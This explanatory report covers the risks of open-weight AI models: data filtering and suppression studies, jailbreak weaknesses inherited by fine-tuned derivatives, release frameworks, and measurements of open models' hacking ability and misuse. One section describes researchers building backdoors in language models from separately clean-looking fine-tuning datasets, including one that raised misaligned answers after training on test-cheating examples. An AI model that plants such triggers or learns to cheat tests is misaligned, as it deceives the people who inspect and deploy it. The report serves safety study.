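Two studies from 2026 compare filtering training data with other methods, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared it with unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge a model has already acquired. In models with 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 1.5 to 13 times as much text to undo filtering as to undo unlearning, depending on the kind of filter. The most durable kind removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. Filtering's advantage grew with model size, but larger models also needed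 less retraining, relative to their original training, to recover the knowledge.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second step to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one:

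| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

The trend is encouraging, but two million tokens is only about 15 novels' worth of text. In the largest model, suppression also harmed answers about biology, the subject closest to medicine that the researchers wanted to keep, somewhat more than filtering did. The figures can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi used much smaller models, medicine is a broader subject, and they measured how well a model predicts medical papers, not how well it answers questions about dangerous biology.

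Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering training data works for whole fields of science but does little to stop simpler behaviours, such as producing abuse or complying with harmful requests. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A developer also has to choose what to filter before training. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after release, the developer can leave it out of the next model, but the released one keeps it.

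### How faults pass to other models

*One Leak Away* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses to jailbreaks from the models they were built on, and that an attacker can use the published original to prepare attacks on its derivatives. A company might be exposed this way even if it keeps its fine-tuned version private.

Faults can also enter through the data people use for fine-tuning, and checking each dataset separately may not reveal them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. But a model trained on these lists plus 100,000 clean lists written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never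 when it did not.

Clarke and colleagues attribute the result to contrast. Every list in the first dataset came with the name Michael, so nothing in the training linked German to the name rather than to writing lists. The clean lists showed that the task did not call for German, which left the name as the best explanation. The effect also appeared with a harmful trait. A model trained on examples of cheating on tests, given with a prompt that asked for cheating, gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time under that prompt. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate to 16%, although answers under a normal prompt did not change.

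Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on data from several sources could therefore create a backdoor from parts that each passed inspection. Makers of closed models face the same danger, but they can withdraw the affected model. The number experiment worked because both models started from the same weights, which earlier research had found necessary for passing on traits through unrelated data. Many derivatives of a popular open-weight model share their starting weights, so one could pass a trait to another through harmless-looking text. Shared weights are not always necessary, though, since Clarke and colleagues produced a similar effect without them, using bird names copied from an 1838 book.

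Researchers created these backdoors deliberately in small models, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the poisoned data. The experiments show that testing the finished model can reveal a backdoor that inspecting each dataset misses, provided the tester happens to use the trigger. They don't measure how often such backdoors arise by accident.

### Proposals for managing open-weight releases

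If developers can't reliably correct a model after release, they have to do more beforehand. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a plan for this, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may release a green model in full, provided the risk is acceptable even after malicious modification. A yellow model calls for a restricted or gradual release, and a red one should stay unreleased. Because a developer loses control of released weights, the framework would treat a given capability as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

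Under staged release, a developer first gives access to a few testers, then perhaps to customers through an interface, and only later publishes the weights. Until then, it can still correct the model for everyone. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for about two weeks. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example to follow, but Z.ai is judging its own release, and the framework describes no flaw that the early testers found or Z.ai repaired.

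The length of the delay matters. If testers have a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw each week,

chance of finding it before release = 1 − 0.9ʷ

where w is the number of weeks. Two weeks gives them a 19% chance and six months a 94% chance. But a model that is six months late may have few users left to win, so a developer in a close race has a strong reason to choose two weeks.

Developers could also test what their models can do after someone has tampered with them, because tests that leave a model's refusals in place can badly understate the danger. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it for biological and cyber misuse and compared them with other open and closed models. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Such a test shows only what the developer's staff could get the model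 to do with the methods available at the time, and attackers can keep working on a released model for years.

The third proposal is to track a model's descendants so that users of those descendants can at least be warned about a fault. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights, and researchers can compare two models' weights to see whether one descends from the other. Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models this way, but charting all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and current methods are less reliable for models that blend several parents. Fine-tuning and other common modifications can erase the marks. Tracking also works only on copies that somebody can inspect, which excludes those on private computers.

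Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 for these and similar measures:

| Measure | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Tests of tampered versions | 1 of 10 |
| Training to resist tampering | None |
| Staged release | None |
| Tracking of descendants | None |

Some developers may have taken measures they did not report. The survey also stops in October 2025, before Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3. Even the six that mention training data often gave it only a few sentences, and some described later safety training instead of filtering the original data.

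A developer could keep the ability to change or withdraw a model through split deployment, in which users run part of the model on their own computers and the developer runs the rest. Casper and colleagues treat this as a possible step before full release. Split deployment makes the model slower, and attackers have been able to reconstruct the missing part when it is small. It also removes much of the appeal of open weights, because users need the developer's server for every answer and can be cut off as easily as customers of a closed model.

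## How far released models trail the leaders, and what misuse follows

Nobody can recall a released model or make its users keep the safeguards, so the danger depends heavily on how capable the model is. Open-weight models have so far trailed the best closed ones. Researchers measure this lag on a given test by finding a leading closed model that did about as well as the open one and counting the months between the two releases.

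### Seventy tasks and a simulated network

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen need only a technical background, while eight usually need more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

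The second test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 sequential steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI has few such networks, so it treats this test as weaker evidence. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a long plan.

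AISI concludes that released models trail the leaders by four to seven months. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. If each run had a 1% chance of success, 71 runs would have a 51% chance of at least one success, but repeated runs don't help if the model can never get past a certain step. These figures use the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so real costs may differ.

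The simulated network had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so the test overstates what they could do to a well-protected company. On the other hand, AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models. It tested only hacking.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, and so about four months behind the leaders. It rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

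But the four-month lag describes past progress, and did not show how long open-weight models would take to match the next jump by closed models. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Mythos Preview, which was only about two months older, scored 57%.

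### Kimi K3

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot AI published its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, which the institutes tested with their filters switched off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives some of the figures in more detail:

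| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress in the 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the full network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had been given access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The assessment was less thorough than that of GLM-5.2 because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests the institutes could run.

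Kimi K3 was close to the leading American models on general tests but weak at hacking. The Decoder suggests this is due to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so those answers would have taught Kimi K3 little about it. The results would also fit a decision by Moonshot to concentrate on other skills. If distillation is the explanation, filters on closed models slow the spread of hacking skill as well as preventing direct misuse. A developer can still teach a model to hack by training it on hacking tasks of its own, and Z.ai announced a model trained that way four weeks after Kimi K3 appeared.

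### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company made it entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, then two months old, on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models build attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and 78% for Mythos 5. The gain over GLM-5.2 was bigger than the company had intended. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find and confirm flaws, GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5, at 84.5% against 83.8%.

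In another of Z.ai's tests, reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. GLM-5.3 seemed to have caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, and even the result on finding flaws may overstate its ability. Pogorelec reports that when the security firm Irregular later had GLM-5.3 look for flaws planted in open-source code, code it had memorized in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined.

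Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it could enforce that limit only on its own service.

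On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 followed on 29 September, about a month after the model's weights were released. In it, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though defenders could benefit too. They also tested the model against Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. The difference is small enough to be chance.

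Z.ai anticipated such worries at the launch, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) also describes GLM-5.3 as a cheap way for companies to check their own systems. In the strongest example of defensive use, Hugging Face investigated the July breach with an open model that Axios identified as GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3.

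This argument is stronger for a small company, which can fix the flaws it finds in its own code, than for volunteer maintainers who are already overloaded with reports.

### Measurements since August

Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 2 October, after testing GLM-5.2, that the ability to build advanced attacks had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. Four weeks later, it published results for GLM-5.3 that suggested otherwise. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes those results in detail.

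GLM-5.3 at first averaged only 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute found from the records that the model had never submitted anything for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the testers corrected three settings in the software that passes messages to the model, its average rose to 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 gained control of what the program ran on eight tasks, and GLM-5.2 on none. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22 and gained control once, but that result seems to come from the institute's earlier round, before it changed the settings. A tester who relied on the first score would have seriously underestimated the harm GLM-5.3 could do.

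The institute adds that V8 was running alone, without the barriers a real browser puts around it, and that the model's training data may have included published attacks on these flaws. The results therefore don't show that GLM-5.3 could break into an up-to-date browser or discover new flaws in one.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, bases its estimate on an index that combines several tests. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 realistic multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. Irregular first saw closed models make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months.

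| Test | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| CAISI, combined hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Fasano and colleagues, building attacks | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry, combined hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Irregular, attacks with several stages | GLM-5.3 | About 8 |

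Open-weight models trail the leaders by less on single tasks than on long attacks, which are closer to what a criminal would have to carry out. The later figures don't clearly show that the lag shrank further between June and August, but the tests differ too much to rule that out.

### The time to prepare

AISI values the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws in their own systems before an equally capable open-weight model appears. After that, anyone can use the open-weight model to look for the same flaws without a provider monitoring them.

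A lag of four to seven months leaves little time to repair software. If a developer takes the usual 90 days to prepare a fix and a customer takes another 90 to install it, the repair takes six months. A seven-month lag would leave the customer a month to spare, but a four-month lag would leave the customer exposed for two months. In practice many repairs take longer, and by November maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws reported to them through Project Glasswing.

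The head start also goes only to those with access. A hospital or a town council could not use Mythos Preview on its own systems, so it benefited only if its suppliers did and it installed their updates.

The measured lag doesn't apply to biology, where a lag of a few months would achieve much less anyway. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were right.

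### Marginal risk

How much a release matters also depends on its marginal risk, since attackers may already have equally good tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose that anyone who claims a release is dangerous should name the threat, say how large the risk and how good the defences would be without open models, give evidence of what the release adds, explain how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and state their assumptions. The researchers reviewed earlier studies and found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse. They thought the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had made much easier to produce.

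The most plausible threat from GLM-5.3 is that people with little skill will use it to turn published flaws into working attacks on unpatched systems. In August 2026 attackers could already download GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but neither had achieved arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws in the joint assessment. GLM-5.3 achieved it on seven in the Japanese test, at an estimated cost of about $17 per task. The test setups differed, but the release very probably gave unskilled attackers a new capability.

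It helped the best state hackers much less, since they can write such attacks themselves. It also adds little danger for people who install updates promptly, because the tests used flaws that already have patches. The added danger for everyone else depends on whether attackers could have got the same help by evading a closed model's filters. Fasano and colleagues found that simple evasion techniques failed against Claude, but determined attackers can try other techniques or use a less careful provider.

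If another company would have released an equally capable model two months after GLM-5.3, most of GLM-5.3's marginal risk lies in those two months. Its marginal benefits also depend on the alternatives. A defender who could already use a good closed scanner gains only a lower price, but one whom the closed models refuse, as they refused Hugging Face, gains much more.

### What people have done with the models

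The best-documented misuse of language models involves closed ones. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it reported that a group it believed the Chinese state supported had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic could describe these attacks in detail and close the accounts because the attackers' requests to Claude had passed through its servers.

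Evidence about open-weight models is more scattered. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025 that malicious software had used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write its commands. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions reports of attackers running open-weight models on hijacked cloud systems. In August 2026 the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. That case is ambiguous because an open-source agent can run on a closed model. The evidence is much clearer for images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found nearly 3,000 illegal AI-generated images of child abuse on a single forum, and reported that offenders were using openly available image generators.

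Blanco reports that Lambert thinks the absence of serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against the more alarming predictions, because people would notice a sudden wave of disastrous attacks even if they could not tell which model was responsible. It says less about ordinary crime. The number of cases on record is

recorded cases = actual cases × share detected × share traced to the model × share made public

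Suppose criminals misuse a closed model 100 times, and its provider detects and publishes 20 of the cases. They misuse an open-weight model 500 times, but investigators trace only one case in 100 to the model, for example when the attacker leaves it on a hacked computer. The record would then contain 20 cases for the closed model and five for the open one, although criminals misused the open one five times as often. If they had misused the open model only ten times, there would be a 90% chance of no recorded cases.

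The closed providers' figures are incomplete too, because providers can miss an attacker who splits a job into innocent-looking requests, and they choose what to publish. Closed models also have far more users, so even a complete count would not show which kind of model is more dangerous per user. Companies that host open-weight models for others can keep records, as Hugging Face could in the Ukrainian case, where the software reached Qwen through Hugging Face's service, but nobody can do this for a model on a private computer.

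### Whether one release matters

One reading of this evidence is that hacking ability will spread whatever any single developer does. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all released models that trail the leading closed models by months, and Z.ai more than doubled its score on building attacks through fine-tuning alone. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, another company would probably have released a comparable model soon. On this view, governments should focus on repairing software and giving defenders good tools.

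The other reading is that each release still determines when the preparation time ends. Suppose four companies could release a model with a given ability 4, 6, 7 and 12 months after the closed leader. If all of them release as soon as they can, defenders have four months. If only the first holds back, defenders have six, and if the first three hold back, they have twelve. The first company acting alone can add only two months, which may not seem worth the customers it would lose, while an agreement among the first three could add eight. A release may also bring later ones forward, because competitors can fine-tune the published weights instead of training their own model.

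Both readings can be true, in which case the dispute is about what defenders would do with a few more months. At the pace of repairs between May and November, two more months would have let open-source maintainers patch about 200 of the more than 4,000 flaws reported by Anthropic that had no known fix. The extra time would help more in organisations that already have the patches but haven't installed them.
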